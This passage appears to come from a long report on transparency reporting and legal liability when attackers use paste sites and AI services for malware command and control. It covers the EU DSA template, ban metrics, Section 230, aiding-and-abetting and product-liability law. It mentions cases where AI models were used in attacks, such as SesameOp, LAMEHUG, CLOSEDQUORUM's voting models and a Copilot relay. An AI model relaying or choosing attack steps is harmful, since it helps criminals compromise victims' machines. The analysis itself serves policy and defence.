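The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, requires companies that carry or host other people's content to report on their moderation at least once a year. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must report twice a year. Small companies below that user threshold are exempt, so a paste site with a handful of staff might not have to report, even if many attackers depend on it.

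The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) has required companies to use a common template for transparency reports since July 2025. Companies must count, by category, the notices they receive from outsiders who consider something illegal, and give the median time in hours between receiving a notice and acting on it. They report separately on action they took on their own initiative, including how much of it followed purely automated detection and how many accounts they suspended or closed. They must also publish how many complaints they received about their decisions, how many decisions they reversed and how long that took.

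This is a large improvement on most voluntary reports, but it has no obvious category for malware. Phishing has its own sub-category under scams and fraud, while malware is not listed there or under risks to public security. One company can put malware under "other" and describe it, but another may file it elsewhere.

The time measure applies only to notices, so it doesn't show how long an attacker used an account before the company's own systems detected the abuse. Companies may also leave out notices they decided not to act on. A company that rejected 990 of 1,000 notices and acted on the other 10 within an hour could report a median of less than an hour.

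The template also includes a measure of exposure, such as the share of all views that went to illegal or prohibited content. This makes sense for a violent video, but a command for an implant may reach only one machine, and the messages that SesameOp kept in an OpenAI account had no public views.

AI providers' transparency reports may miss the most relevant activity. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers May to December 2025 and only those parts of Claude.ai, its consumer application, that fall under the Act. Malware that queries a model with an API key doesn't go through Claude.ai. Anthropic filled in the reporting template as far as it could, but says the format is "not always suitable" for a service like Claude.ai. It reports only once a year because it estimates that it has well under 45 million EU users.

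| | Malware or C2 counted separately | Own detections separated from outside reports | Time to action | Appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discord | No; part of deceptive practices | No | No | Yes, by category |
| GitHub's Transparency Center | No | Only a count of automated scanning | Not in the headline figures | Yes, but without malware |
| Anthropic's ban totals | No | No | No | Yes, as one total |
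| EU template | Not under fraud or public security, though phishing is | Yes | Median, for outside notices only | Yes, with reversals |

### What the first reports on the template show

The largest platforms published their first reports using the template in February 2026, covering the second half of 2025. Most other companies won't have to use it for a full year of data until their reports for 2026, which are due by the end of February 2027.

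The European Commission says in *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) that people can now easily compare the volume of moderation decisions across platforms, and can check the reports against the DSA Transparency Database, a public EU collection in which platforms must file a record of each decision. In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) ran that check on eight large social media platforms, using 630 million records. They found problems with all eight, and some figures differed widely between the reports and the database.

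Snapchat's database records showed about 1.76 million actions in response to ordinary users' notices, while its report listed 2,961. For YouTube, the report had the higher figure, with 30 million own-initiative actions on users' content compared with about 170,000 in the database. Facebook's two figures for own-initiative actions were within about 7% of each other, so consistent reporting is possible. Trujillo and colleagues suspect that different teams or systems produce the two sets of figures and interpret the rules differently. That seems more likely than concealment, since a company trying to hide something would be unlikely to publish two contradictory numbers.

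Platforms must file records of their decisions "without undue delay", but the median time between making a decision and reporting it was 17.6 days at TikTok and 30.9 days at X.

High accuracy figures can hide how much abuse a system misses. Facebook reported that its automated moderation had 100% accuracy, after rounding, but only 52% recall. Recall is the share of violating content that a system catches, so by Facebook's own figures its software missed nearly half. Both figures can be true because most posts are harmless, and leaving a harmless post alone counts as a correct decision. YouTube reported 99% accuracy for users' content with 0.15% recall, a figure so low that it may reflect an unusual definition or an error. C2 is much rarer than ordinary rule-breaking, so a system that caught none of it would still be almost 100% accurate.

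Rare events are also the easiest to lose in bad data. YouTube reported 84 actions after notices from trusted flaggers (organisations that regulators recognise as experts in illegal content), but the database contained one. A yearly count of C2 accounts might be similarly small. Trujillo and colleagues recommend clearer definitions and automatic checks before publication. The checks would catch many formatting errors, and a malware category would need both measures from the start.

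### Why a count of bans says little

Even an accurate count of bans can mislead, because it doesn't show what share of abusive accounts a provider removed or how quickly. Suppose Provider A has 20,000 abusive accounts and bans 10,000 of them, after a median of 30 days. Provider B has 600 abusive accounts and bans 500, after a median of two days. B removed 83% of its abusive accounts and A removed 50%, and B was much faster, but if each published only its total, A would appear to do 20 times as much.

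Provider A's total would probably rise further if it made registration easier for attackers. If Provider B's checks improved enough to keep most attackers from getting accounts, its total would fall, and a careless reader might conclude that it had stopped trying to prevent abuse.

The comparison depends on the 20,000 and the 600, and no real provider knows such numbers exactly. A provider would have to estimate prevalence, the number or share of accounts in abusive use, including those it hasn't caught. Reviewing a random sample works for spam, but if one account in 100,000 carries C2, reviewers would have to examine a million accounts to find about ten. A provider could instead sample suspicious-looking accounts more heavily and correct for the oversampling.

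A provider could also compare its list of banned accounts with someone else's list of abusive ones. Suppose outside researchers, working independently, find 60 abusive accounts at Provider B, and B has already banned 50 of them. This suggests B catches about five in six. If B has banned 500 accounts in all, the total number of abusive accounts is about 600 (500 × 60 ÷ 50). This estimate is much better than none, but it is probably too low, because both lists will tend to contain the careless attackers.

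### Measures that would help

Another useful measure is the share of banned accounts that the provider found before an outside report. It would show whether the monitoring works without help, which remains unclear in the SesameOp case. The provider should publish the number of outside reports alongside this share, since a company whose abuse mailbox was too full to accept reports would also appear to find nearly all the accounts itself.

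Providers should publish both the median time to action and the 90th percentile, the time within which they handled 90% of cases. Suppose a provider bans 60 of 100 accounts within a day, 25 within a week and 15 after three months. The median is less than a day, which doesn't reflect the long delay in banning the last 15 accounts, but the 90th percentile is three months. Providers should also count open cases at their current age. Otherwise the figures leave out the slowest cases, as abuse.ch's early averages did.

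A provider's response time also depends on when it starts counting. Much of the content that Yao and colleagues reported had been online for months before anyone had a malware sample to report. A provider that counts only from the report leaves out this earlier period, which may be the longer one. It could also estimate the time from the first abusive use, at least for accounts whose logs go back far enough.

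Reporting the share of bans reversed helps show whether a provider is improving its other figures by banning too readily. Successful appeals are only a rough measure of mistaken bans, for the reasons that apply to Anthropic's figures. A better method is to have different reviewers re-examine a random sample of bans, whether or not anyone appealed. Providers should separately report bans of customers whose keys were stolen, because the abuse was real but the customer wasn't responsible for it.

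Finally, a provider could publish the share of banned attackers who return within a set period, such as 90 days. If ten people held 300 of the 500 accounts Provider B banned, B removed far fewer attackers than accounts. Discord already disables accounts for evading bans, but counts them together with fake accounts and other manipulation. A provider can count only the returns it recognises, so the figure may rise when its detection improves. The figure is more useful for following one provider's known attackers over time than for ranking companies.

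### The case for secrecy

Providers have some good reasons to publish less than this. An attacker who learns that a provider usually closes C2 accounts after two days can move to a new account every day. If a provider reports a single C2 ban in a quarter, the person behind that account learns that the provider closed it for C2 and not for spam. Figures for each detection method could also show attackers which one to avoid.

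Disclosure can also spoil an investigation, which is presumably why Microsoft filed under seal when it sued the sellers of stolen AI access. Publishing response times might even discourage investigation, because a provider could lower its median by closing the first account it found instead of watching long enough to find the rest.

Most of these problems concern details and timing. Publishing a figure months after the events can't tip off the target of an investigation that has already ended, and a provider could leave out open cases and add them later. The EU template already gives companies two months after each reporting period to publish, and it allows corrected versions.

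Providers can handle small numbers by aggregating them, for example by reporting "fewer than ten" instead of one or by combining several quarters. They could also give one median for all malware cases without saying which signals led to them. Attackers would still learn from the median roughly how long an account lasts, but those who run many accounts can measure that themselves. AI providers' case reports probably give away more than a yearly median would, because they describe attackers' methods and sometimes how the company traced them.

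Delaying or aggregating the numbers doesn't help outsiders check them, and the contradictions that Trujillo and colleagues found are a good reason to check. An independent auditor could examine individual cases in confidence and publish only whether the totals and times were correct. The DSA's rules on risk assessments and audits of very large platforms offer a model for this. Under those rules, a company may remove from the public version any passages that would create serious security weaknesses, but it must give regulators the complete report and explain what it removed.

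## When the law holds a provider liable for an attacker's use

The attacker is most clearly liable for a malware attack, but victims rarely know who that is, and a judgment against an unidentified criminal abroad seldom produces any money. A victim may therefore seek compensation from the company whose service carried the commands. No court appears to have decided whether an AI provider is liable when attackers use its service for command and control (C2). In the nearest case, Microsoft's lawsuit over stolen access to AI services, the provider was the plaintiff. Anyone assessing a provider's liability therefore has to reason from rulings about terrorists on social media, music piracy, fraudulent advertisements and chatbots.

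In most of those cases, the result depended on what the provider did, what it knew and whether it caused the loss.

### How the facts differ

| | Paste site that holds a C2 address | OpenAI's storage in SesameOp | Model that chooses the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the provider did | Stored and displayed text the attacker wrote | Stored and returned encrypted text the attacker wrote; no model ran | Generated an answer, either a new command or a choice from the attacker's list |
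| What it could know | Very little before a report; afterwards, the exact post and how the malware decodes it | An odd pattern of account activity; after Microsoft's report, the key and the account | The readable request and answer, and sometimes the attacker's purpose |
| What cutting off access would change | Implants that know only that post get no further address | This channel closes, but the intruders may have others | The malware may stall, use stored instructions or ask another model |

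A company that runs a model does more than a paste site and can usually read more of what passes through its service. But its part in the loss may be the hardest to prove, because the attacker may not have needed the model. LAMEHUG's operators could presumably have written their own commands, whereas many of the malware samples that relied on Pastebin had no other way to find their server.

CLOSEDQUORUM makes the problem worse because its four models vote. Suppose three vote to steal data and one votes to wait. If any one of the three had refused, the vote would still have been two to one for theft, so each company could say that its model's answer made no difference. Courts have dealt with this problem before. When two fires merge and destroy a house that either would have burned down, courts can treat each fire as a cause. But the victim would still have to find out how each model voted.

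A person infected while a reported file awaits the abuse desk's review can argue that a faster response would have prevented the loss, but someone whose passwords were stolen before anybody reported the file can't make that argument.

### Section 230 and who wrote the command

In the United States, the provider's first defence is usually Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996. It prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of "information provided by another information content provider". A victim who sues Pastebin for leaving up an attacker's post is treating it as the post's publisher, so the claim fails. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court held that such claims fail even if the service had received a complaint about the post.

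The rule also covers harmful code. In *Green v. America Online* (2003), a man sued AOL because a program that another user sent through a chat room froze his computer. He argued that the program wasn't "information", but the court disagreed and ruled for AOL. An encoded server address on a paste site is an easier case. SesameOp's stored messages probably fall under the same rule, since the attackers wrote all of them.

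Section 230 doesn't apply to federal criminal law or intellectual property, and it covers only claims that treat the service as a publisher. In *Doe v. Internet Brands* (2016), the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, allowed a claim that a website had failed to warn a user about criminals it knew were using the site to find victims. The website could have given that warning without removing anything. By the same reasoning, Section 230 might not protect a provider that found a list of infected machines in an attacker's account and told nobody, though the victim would still have to show that the provider had a duty to warn.

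The dispute over AI concerns the words "provided by another" in Section 230. The statute defines a content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information, so one piece of text can have two creators. When the Supreme Court heard *Gonzalez v. Google* in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that text composed by an AI would not be protected, but the Court decided the case without ruling on Section 230. In January 2026, *Outcry over Grok images highlights key US legal question about AI* (Swift, 2026) still described whether a model is a creator or a host as an open question.

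Two rulings that a federal judge in California issued on the same day in March 2026 suggest where the limits of a provider's liability may lie. Both concerned fraudulent investment advertisements on Facebook. According to *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), a post on law professor Eric Goldman's blog, the plaintiffs in *Bouck v. Meta* alleged that Meta's AI tool had written some of the false text, and the judge refused to dismiss the case under Section 230. The plaintiffs in *Suddeth v. Meta* complained only that Meta's algorithms had spread the scammers' advertisements, and the judge dismissed their claims. Goldman suggests that *Bouck* could be read to mean that Section 230 doesn't protect new text from a model but may protect text that the model repeats word for word.

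On that reading, the model's part in LAMEHUG is unprotected, because it turned a description into a command that hadn't existed before. Copilot's part in Check Point's demonstration looks protected, at least where it repeated the attacker's command exactly. CLOSEDQUORUM is harder to classify. Its developer wrote all the options and the model only picked one, which resembles an algorithm choosing which post to show. A victim would argue that the harm came from that choice, which the model made.

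*Bouck* is a limited precedent. The judge had to assume that the plaintiffs' allegations were true, and in June he dismissed the case because federal securities law barred it. Some lawyers also read Section 230 more broadly. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* argues that its protection extends to generative AI, partly by analogy with algorithms that pass on users' content regardless of what it contains. That analogy fits a relay fairly well but is a poor fit for a model that writes a command. The law firm Munger, Tolles & Olson (2026) sees courts becoming more reluctant to apply Section 230 to generative AI, at least when a defendant seeks early dismissal.

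Plaintiffs can also avoid the dispute by suing over a system's design or safety features rather than content. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, such claims have sometimes gone ahead where claims against a publisher would have failed. A victim might argue, for example, that xAI was careless to let anonymous visitors direct Grok to any web page.

Even where Section 230 protects a provider, the provider may now have to wait longer for that protection. In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit dismissed Meta's immediate appeal of a lower court ruling that had partly rejected its Section 230 defence. Under the opinion, Nguyen (2026), in *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, a company in that position generally has to wait for the case to end before it appeals. Mike Masnick, writing for the technology blog Techdirt, objects that the main value of Section 230 was to end weak cases early.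 The decision matters most to a small paste site, which might run out of money before it can bring an appeal it would have won.

### When a provider knowingly helps

Even when Section 230 doesn't protect a provider, the victim still needs a legal claim to hold it liable. One possibility is aiding and abetting, which means knowingly giving substantial help to someone else's wrongdoing.

The leading case is *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023). The family of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Google and Facebook under a law that lets victims of terrorism sue those who aid it. They argued that the companies knew the group was using their services, recommended its content to users and did too little to remove it. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the companies. The Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Finds Tech Companies Not Liable for Terrorism*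 explains that the Court required conscious and culpable participation, which the family hadn't alleged.

MTSU's *Twitter v. Taamneh*, an entry in a university encyclopedia of free-speech law, quotes the Court's central comparison, that phone companies don't aid drug dealers merely because dealers make calls, even if conference calling makes the sale easier. The social media companies had treated the Islamic State like their billion other users, at arm's length. The Court left room for a different result where a provider has a separate legal duty to act but, as the law firm Linklaters notes, didn't decide when such a duty might exist.

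*Taamneh* protects AI providers from the broad claim that they participate in every attack because they know criminals use their products. OpenAI has this general knowledge, since it publishes reports about criminals who use ChatGPT. A claim about one account is stronger. If a provider received the malware and the API key, confirmed that the account served only that malware and still left it open, it would be much less like a phone company that merely carries criminals' calls. No such failure is publicly known in the SesameOp or PROMPTFLUX cases.

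The Supreme Court went further in *Cox v. Sony*, decided in March 2026. Record companies had sent the internet provider Cox more than 163,000 notices about customers who shared music illegally. *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (Ochoa, 2026) reports that over two years Cox cut off 32 subscribers for repeat infringement and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury awarded the record companies $1 billion. The Supreme Court overturned the finding of liability and held that a provider is liable for a customer's infringement only if it intended that use, and that knowledge alone isn't enough. The plaintiff can prove intent by showing that the provider encouraged infringement or tailored its service to it.

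If courts applied this test to malware, most general-purpose services would pass easily. Pastebin and OpenAI forbid malware, and people use both for many lawful purposes. Sellers such as WraithTools, which advertised a botnet, would fail, as would the operators of Kriminal, a repackaged version of Grok sold to criminals. xAI would probably not be liable under this test for supplying the underlying model, even if it had been slow to notice the misuse.

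But *Cox* is a copyright decision. The majority reasoned that the Copyright Act doesn't mention liability for other people's infringement, and it borrowed its two categories from patent law. Neither reason settles how a state court should treat a claim over a computer break-in. Ochoa points out that the Court's trademark standard still covers a supplier that continues to serve someone it knows, or has reason to know, is infringing, though he expects defendants to challenge that standard. In *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026), the Congressional Research Service expects the ruling to make copyright suits against AI companies harder, but makes no such prediction for other kinds of claim.

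Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but would have kept the ordinary rules on aiding and abetting. In her view, Cox didn't know enough, because a notice identified a household's connection but not which family member, or which neighbour with the Wi-Fi password, had shared the file. That reasoning would be less helpful to an AI provider if only an implant used the account. It would help if the attacker had stolen a customer's key, because the customer's legitimate requests and the attacker's would arrive through the same account.

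In a related criticism of the majority, Ochoa argues that a company providing a service can stop serving a customer, whereas a company that sells a video recorder has no further contact with the buyer. The point applies even more to AI providers, which receive every request and answer each one separately.

What counts as knowledge is less clear when software reviews the content. Meta argued in *Bouck* that it didn't know the advertisements were fraudulent because an automated system had reviewed them. The judge called this "confounding", since Meta had chosen to use the software. Goldman thinks the judge moved too quickly past the difficult question of when a machine's processing amounts to a company's knowledge. The lawyers Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, discussing false-advertising claims, think a plaintiff would probably need to show that a platform knew more than a routine review of the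 content would reveal. A provider has no real knowledge of an attack if its classifier scored the request as harmless, but the victim has a much better case if the classifier flagged the same account 50 times and nobody looked at the results.

### Negligence and someone else's crime

A provider can be liable for negligence even if it didn't know about the attack. The victim has to prove that the provider owed them a duty of care, that it acted carelessly, that this caused the loss and that the law compensates that kind of loss. Each of these is difficult to prove for a stranger whose computer an attacker infected.

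American courts generally don't require a business to protect people from criminals unless it has a special relationship with the victim or the criminal, as a hotel has with its guests. Courts are more willing to find a duty when the business itself created the danger. In *Bouck*, the judge let the negligence claim proceed without a special relationship because Meta had allegedly done more than fail to act. On this reasoning, a company whose model wrote a harmful command is more exposed to liability than a company that only stored it.

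The provider would then argue that the attacker's crime was an intervening cause that broke the link between the provider's carelessness and the loss. This argument works best when the crime was unforeseeable. Courts often reject it if the risk of such a crime is what made the conduct careless. They have disagreed for decades about whether drivers who leave their keys in the car are liable when a thief steals and crashes it. AI companies would have trouble calling malware unforeseeable, given how many cases they have published, but they may foresee misuse in general without foreseeing a particular attack.

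OpenAI is making a version of this argument in a Florida federal court, where a woman whose husband died in the 2025 shooting at Florida State University is suing the company. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports her reply that free-speech protections don't cover the company's conduct. A ruling on the duty to warn would also matter for malware cases. Google would have found it harder to plead ignorance in the Gemini CLI case, because the man repeatedly told Gemini to run commands on a dental clinic's machines, although he also claimed to have permission.

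The type of loss is another obstacle. Many states don't allow people with no prior relationship to the defendant to recover purely financial losses through negligence, and most malware victims suffer only that kind of loss. A hospital patient injured because ransomware shut down a ward would have a better claim than a company that lost a week's sales.

Federal hacking law is unlikely to make a provider liable for an attacker's use of its model. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets victims sue whoever violated it, but it expressly rules out claims for negligently designed software. In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit also decided that an AI agent doesn't itself "access" a computer under the Act. According to Techdirt, a person does, and the difficulty is identifying which one. When malware queries a model, the obvious candidate is the attacker.

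### Treating an AI system as a defective product

Some plaintiffs argue that a chatbot is a defective product. In a product-liability case, plaintiffs often don't have to prove carelessness, only that the product was unreasonably dangerous and caused harm. The claim depends first on whether software counts as a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida let product-liability claims about a chatbot application's design go forward. The plaintiff was a mother whose son had killed himself after long conversations with the chatbot. The companies later agreed to settle, so no appeals court reviewed the decision.

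The largest recent cases come from governments. On 14 October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They filed separately but used the same outside lawyers. Their complaints share long identical passages (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). The states allege that ChatGPT reinforces delusions and gives dangerous medical advice. They also allege that it helps users plan violent attacks (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026).

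These suits resemble product-liability cases in their complaints about ChatGPT's design, but they rely on consumer-protection law. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that the states accuse OpenAI of misleading consumers about safety and failing to disclose known risks. The states want civil penalties, damages and changes to ChatGPT. OpenAI says it has built in protections such as parental controls and will work with states on industry-wide rules.

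None of the reported allegations concerns malware, but a state could use the same approach if an AI company exaggerated how well it kept attackers from using its product. The state would have to prove that the company's statements were misleading, but not that a particular answer from the AI led to a particular theft. A malware victim who had never used the product would have more trouble making this claim, since they hadn't relied on what the company told its customers.

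Florida may go further. Its attorney general, who sued OpenAI in June, wants a law that would impose heavy fines, payments to victims and outside monitoring on companies whose chatbots take part in crimes, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes*. Much would depend on what counts as "participating" under such a law. The word would fit a model that chooses between stealing data and waiting better than it would fit OpenAI storing messages it never read.

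### The European safe harbour for hosts

European law gives less protection to a provider that knows about an attack. Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), a company that stores information at a user's request isn't liable for it as long as it doesn't know the information is illegal. Once the company knows, it must act quickly to remove the information or block access to keep this protection. In a claim for damages, it can also lose protection if it knew of facts that made the illegality obvious. Even without this protection, the company is liable only if the victim proves a claim under national law, such as negligence.

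In the EU, hosts must give people an easy way to report illegal content. A report counts as giving the host knowledge of that content only if a careful company could recognise the illegality from it without a detailed legal examination. A report that only links to a meaningless string on a paste site would probably fail this test. One that also includes the malware's decoding method and the server's address could pass, so researchers have a legal as well as a practical reason to send good evidence. Pastebin could ignore such a report in the United States without losing Section 230 protection, but ignoring it in the EU would be a serious risk.

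The DSA also requires a host to inform the authorities promptly if it suspects a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. An attack on a hospital might meet that standard, but stolen passwords rarely would. The Act doesn't require hosts to report other suspected crimes to the police or to warn the owners of infected machines.

EU countries may not impose a general duty on providers to monitor everything they store or to search for illegal activity. Authorities can still order action on specific content. In *Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook* (2019), the EU's highest court allowed national courts to order the removal of identical copies and close equivalents. Authorities could probably order a provider to remove every copy of one encoded address, but an order to decode every post on a site in search of unknown C2 servers would look much more like general monitoring.

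A company doesn't lose the safe harbour merely by investigating voluntarily, but it can lose that protection if it finds an attack and does nothing.

Whether an AI service counts as hosting depends on which part of it the attacker used. SesameOp's messages fit the definition of hosting well, since the attacker supplied them and asked OpenAI to store them, but a model's answer doesn't, because the provider's own system produced it. The DSA doesn't settle the matter, and EU lawmakers adopted it a month before ChatGPT appeared. Anthropic treats only some parts of Claude.ai as covered when it reports under the Act.

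A different safe harbour protects companies that only transmit information, provided they do not select or change what they transmit. An assistant that summarises a web page does both, so a relay such as the one Check Point built with Copilot probably would not qualify. If no safe harbour applies, national courts would decide whether the AI provider had been careless, as they would for any other business.

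The DSA gives users of a service a right to compensation if the provider breaks its duties under the Act. The dental clinic whose computers a criminal controlled through Gemini wasn't using Gemini, so it might have no such claim.

### The new Product Liability Directive

EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put a new Product Liability Directive into national law. It replaces rules from 1985 and treats software, including AI systems and software used over the internet, as a product. It applies only to products that come onto the market after that date, so there may be disputes about whether it covers models released earlier and updated since.

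The directive makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of carelessness, but many malware victims can't use it. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, or the destruction or corruption of data. The directive excludes property used only for work and data used for professional purposes. If ransomware destroys someone's family photographs, they could have a claim, unless they can restore the photographs from a backup at no cost. Someone generally couldn't claim for savings an attacker stole using a copied password, because the directive doesn't cover purely financial loss.

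The victim must also show that the product was defective, meaning that it didn't provide the safety people are entitled to expect. Courts have to consider how people can be expected to use the product. A coding model may not be defective just because it writes an ordinary command for a criminal, since it would write the same command for a system administrator. The victim would have a stronger case if the model continued to help after a user had described an attack in detail. Manufacturers may also argue that a model's answer is only information, which the directive's preamble says is not a product. Victims would reply that they are suing over the model, which is software.

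Under the directive, if a defect and another person's act together cause damage, the manufacturer is liable for all of it, though it can try to recover money from the other person later. The preamble gives the example of an attacker who exploits a security weakness in a product. This makes it difficult for a manufacturer to escape liability simply by blaming the attacker, but the victim still has to prove that a defect contributed to the damage. That would be hard with SesameOp, which used only the normal functions of OpenAI's service.

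To help victims with that proof, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. It can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes either one excessively difficult to prove and the victim has shown that it is likely. This could help a victim who has a copy of the malware but no access to the provider's logs, if the logs still exist.

In 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. It would have let courts presume, under certain conditions, that a company's breach of duty had led to what an AI system did, and both businesses and individuals could have used it. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it later did. A company attacked with the help of an AI model therefore has to rely on national negligence law, which varies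 from country to country. The duties in the EU's AI Act don't in themselves create a right to compensation.

### The French case against Telegram's founder

Criminal liability can extend to the people who run a service as well as the company. In August 2024, French investigating judges placed Telegram's founder, Pavel Durov, under formal investigation a few days after his arrest. The preliminary charges include complicity in running a platform that enabled an organised group to carry out illegal transactions, which carries up to ten years in prison. Other charges concern child sexual abuse material, drug trafficking, refusal to give information to the authorities, and complicity in supplying hacking tools.

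The hacking-tools charge comes closest to malware, but it concerns people offering such tools through Telegram, not implants receiving commands there. The alleged refusal to cooperate also distinguishes the case from SesameOp, in which OpenAI worked with the investigators.

The case had not reached trial by July 2026, when investigating judges questioned Durov for more than six hours. Internetua's *Павла Дурова понад шість годин допитували в Парижі у справі щодо Telegram* (2026), a Ukrainian news report based on AFP's reporting, says his lawyers maintain there is still no evidence to support the charges. It was his fourth interrogation, and his lawyers plan to challenge the French authorities' actions in French and European courts, according to the Russian government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta (2026).

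A conviction could encourage other prosecutors to treat persistent inaction as complicity. But the judges would have to decide what Durov himself knew and intended, so a conviction might do little to settle whether a provider that simply missed an attack is liable.

### Whether providers should be immune

Supporters of immunity worry about legal costs. Masnick values Section 230 because it ends weak lawsuits before they become expensive and puts responsibility on the person who did the harm. Without that protection, a paste site with a few employees couldn't afford to argue in court about every suspicious post, and might delete anything that drew a complaint. That would also remove legitimate material, perhaps including software such as Xray-core that malware also downloads.

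European hosts offer some evidence against the more extreme version of this fear. They have worked under a rule that ties liability to knowledge since the EU's E-Commerce Directive of 2000, and paste sites, cloud storage and messaging apps still operate in Europe. The rule may still do harm, because sites may remove too much without anyone noticing. Figures on appeals rarely show whether a removal was justified.

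Liability might also discourage providers from looking for attacks, because a company that investigates may find something it then has to act on. The DSA partly addresses this by protecting voluntary investigations, and Section 230 protects good-faith decisions to block harmful material. But a provider that finds an attack and hesitates because it isn't sure still risks liability. A court could allow it a reasonable time to check, for example, whether the attacker was using a stolen key.

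Supporters of liability say providers can prevent losses that victims can't. This argument is convincing once a provider knows which account to close, but much weaker before then. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation (2025), which supported the record companies in *Cox*, made a similar distinction when it opposed a blanket rule protecting platforms that facilitate *known* wrongdoing.

The case for holding AI providers liable also rests on authorship. Bhardwaj (2026) argues in *AI companies don't want to be legally responsible for their chatbots* that companies should answer for the real-world harm that AI-generated text causes. A provider designs the model, trains it and charges for its answers, so it has a weaker claim to immunity than a company that only stores other people's words. But even when a model writes a command, the harm can depend on where the command is run. Listing the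 files on a computer is routine unless an attacker does it on someone else's machine, and the provider may have no way to tell whose machine it is.

Liability could also force companies to disclose facts they don't volunteer. In a US lawsuit, OpenAI might have to answer open questions about SesameOp, such as whether anyone warned other victims. If immunity ends the case at the outset, no one can ask those questions in court. Defenders of immunity can reply that a regulator or auditor could get the same answers more cheaply, without waiting for a loss large enough to justify a lawsuit.

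## What duties AI providers should bear

Victims can sue only after a loss, and few have the evidence to win. Lawmakers could instead set duties in advance, requiring AI providers to check who their customers are, limit what unverified customers can do, keep records, act quickly on reports, warn victims and tell the authorities about serious incidents. Each of these duties would burden others as well as the provider, so it matters how much harm a duty would prevent and whether someone else could prevent the same harm with less burden.

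### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

In 1970, the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the cost of accidents should fall on whoever can avoid them most cheaply. For malware that relies on an AI model, that is often the provider. It can disable an API key in minutes, whereas the owners of a thousand infected machines would each have to find the malware. A provider also loses little when an attacker robs a stranger, so without a legal duty it has less reason than the victims to pay for prevention.

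Sometimes other parties can stop an attack more easily than the provider can. A company that has no use for Telegram can block it more easily than Telegram can find one malicious bot, and only the owner of an infected machine can clean it. Who is best placed to act can also change during a case. OpenAI would have had to search the activity of all its customers to find SesameOp's account without help, but closing the account took little effort once Microsoft had supplied its findings. This supports a strong duty for providers to act on good information and a weaker duty to look for it.

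Displacement, where attackers move to other services, reduces the losses that a provider's safeguards prevent overall. Suppose a provider could spend $2 million on a programme that would stop attacks causing $5 million in losses. The programme is worthwhile if none of the harm moves to other services, and breaks even if 60% does. If 70% moves, the programme prevents only $1.5 million in losses, which is less than it costs.

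A law that binds several providers at once could change the result. Suppose four providers face these same costs and losses, and that of the 70% that moves elsewhere, 50 percentage points would go to one of the other three providers and 20 to models that attackers run themselves. If all four adopt the programme, only the 20% escapes, and each provider prevents $4 million in losses for its $2 million. This is a good reason to prefer a legal duty to voluntary effort, since a provider acting alone could reasonably decide that the programme wasn't worth the money. The estimate assumes that attackers who would have switched providers give up when all four shut them out. If they all ran their own models instead, the four providers together would spend $2 million more than the losses they prevented.

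Nobody has real figures like these for AI providers, but shared web hosting offers some evidence. Many websites run on one server, and the hosting company and its customers share responsibility for security. In *Herding Vulnerable Cats*, Tajalizadehkhoob, van Goethem and colleagues (2017) scanned 442,684 domains at 1,259 hosting companies for 15 security indicators, such as whether the software was up to date. They grouped the indicators into four factors and compared the factors with the amount of phishing and malware at each company in the second half of 2016. The factors explained between 10% and 19% of the variation in abuse, after allowing for the companies' size.

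The four factors explain 10% to 19% of the variation in abuse, which is not the share that careless hosts caused or that a duty would remove. The factors also reflect the efforts of website owners, and the researchers found that hosting companies had a significant influence on only two of the four. Still, factors that explain a modest share of the variation can have a large effect. According to the study's model, a company that moved from the worst tenth to the best tenth for web application security would have about a quarter as many phishing incidents.

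The results moderately support placing a duty on providers. The study mainly concerns break-ins to customers' websites, so the closest parallel is a stolen API key rather than an account the attacker opened. It also compares companies over a single period, and phishers kept out by a careful host may have moved to a careless one. That would make the careful host look better without reducing phishing overall.

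### Checking who the customer is

On 29 January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed that cloud companies check customers' identities, much as banks must. The proposal would carry out a January 2021 presidential order on malicious cyber activity and part of an October 2023 order on AI (Crowell & Moring, *Who I(aa)S Your Foreign Customer?*, 2024). Companies would have to identify their foreign customers, which in practice means asking every customer for enough information to tell whether they are foreign. Foreign resellers of US cloud services would have to run the same checks (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *Proposed requirements to mitigate risks posed by malicious use*).

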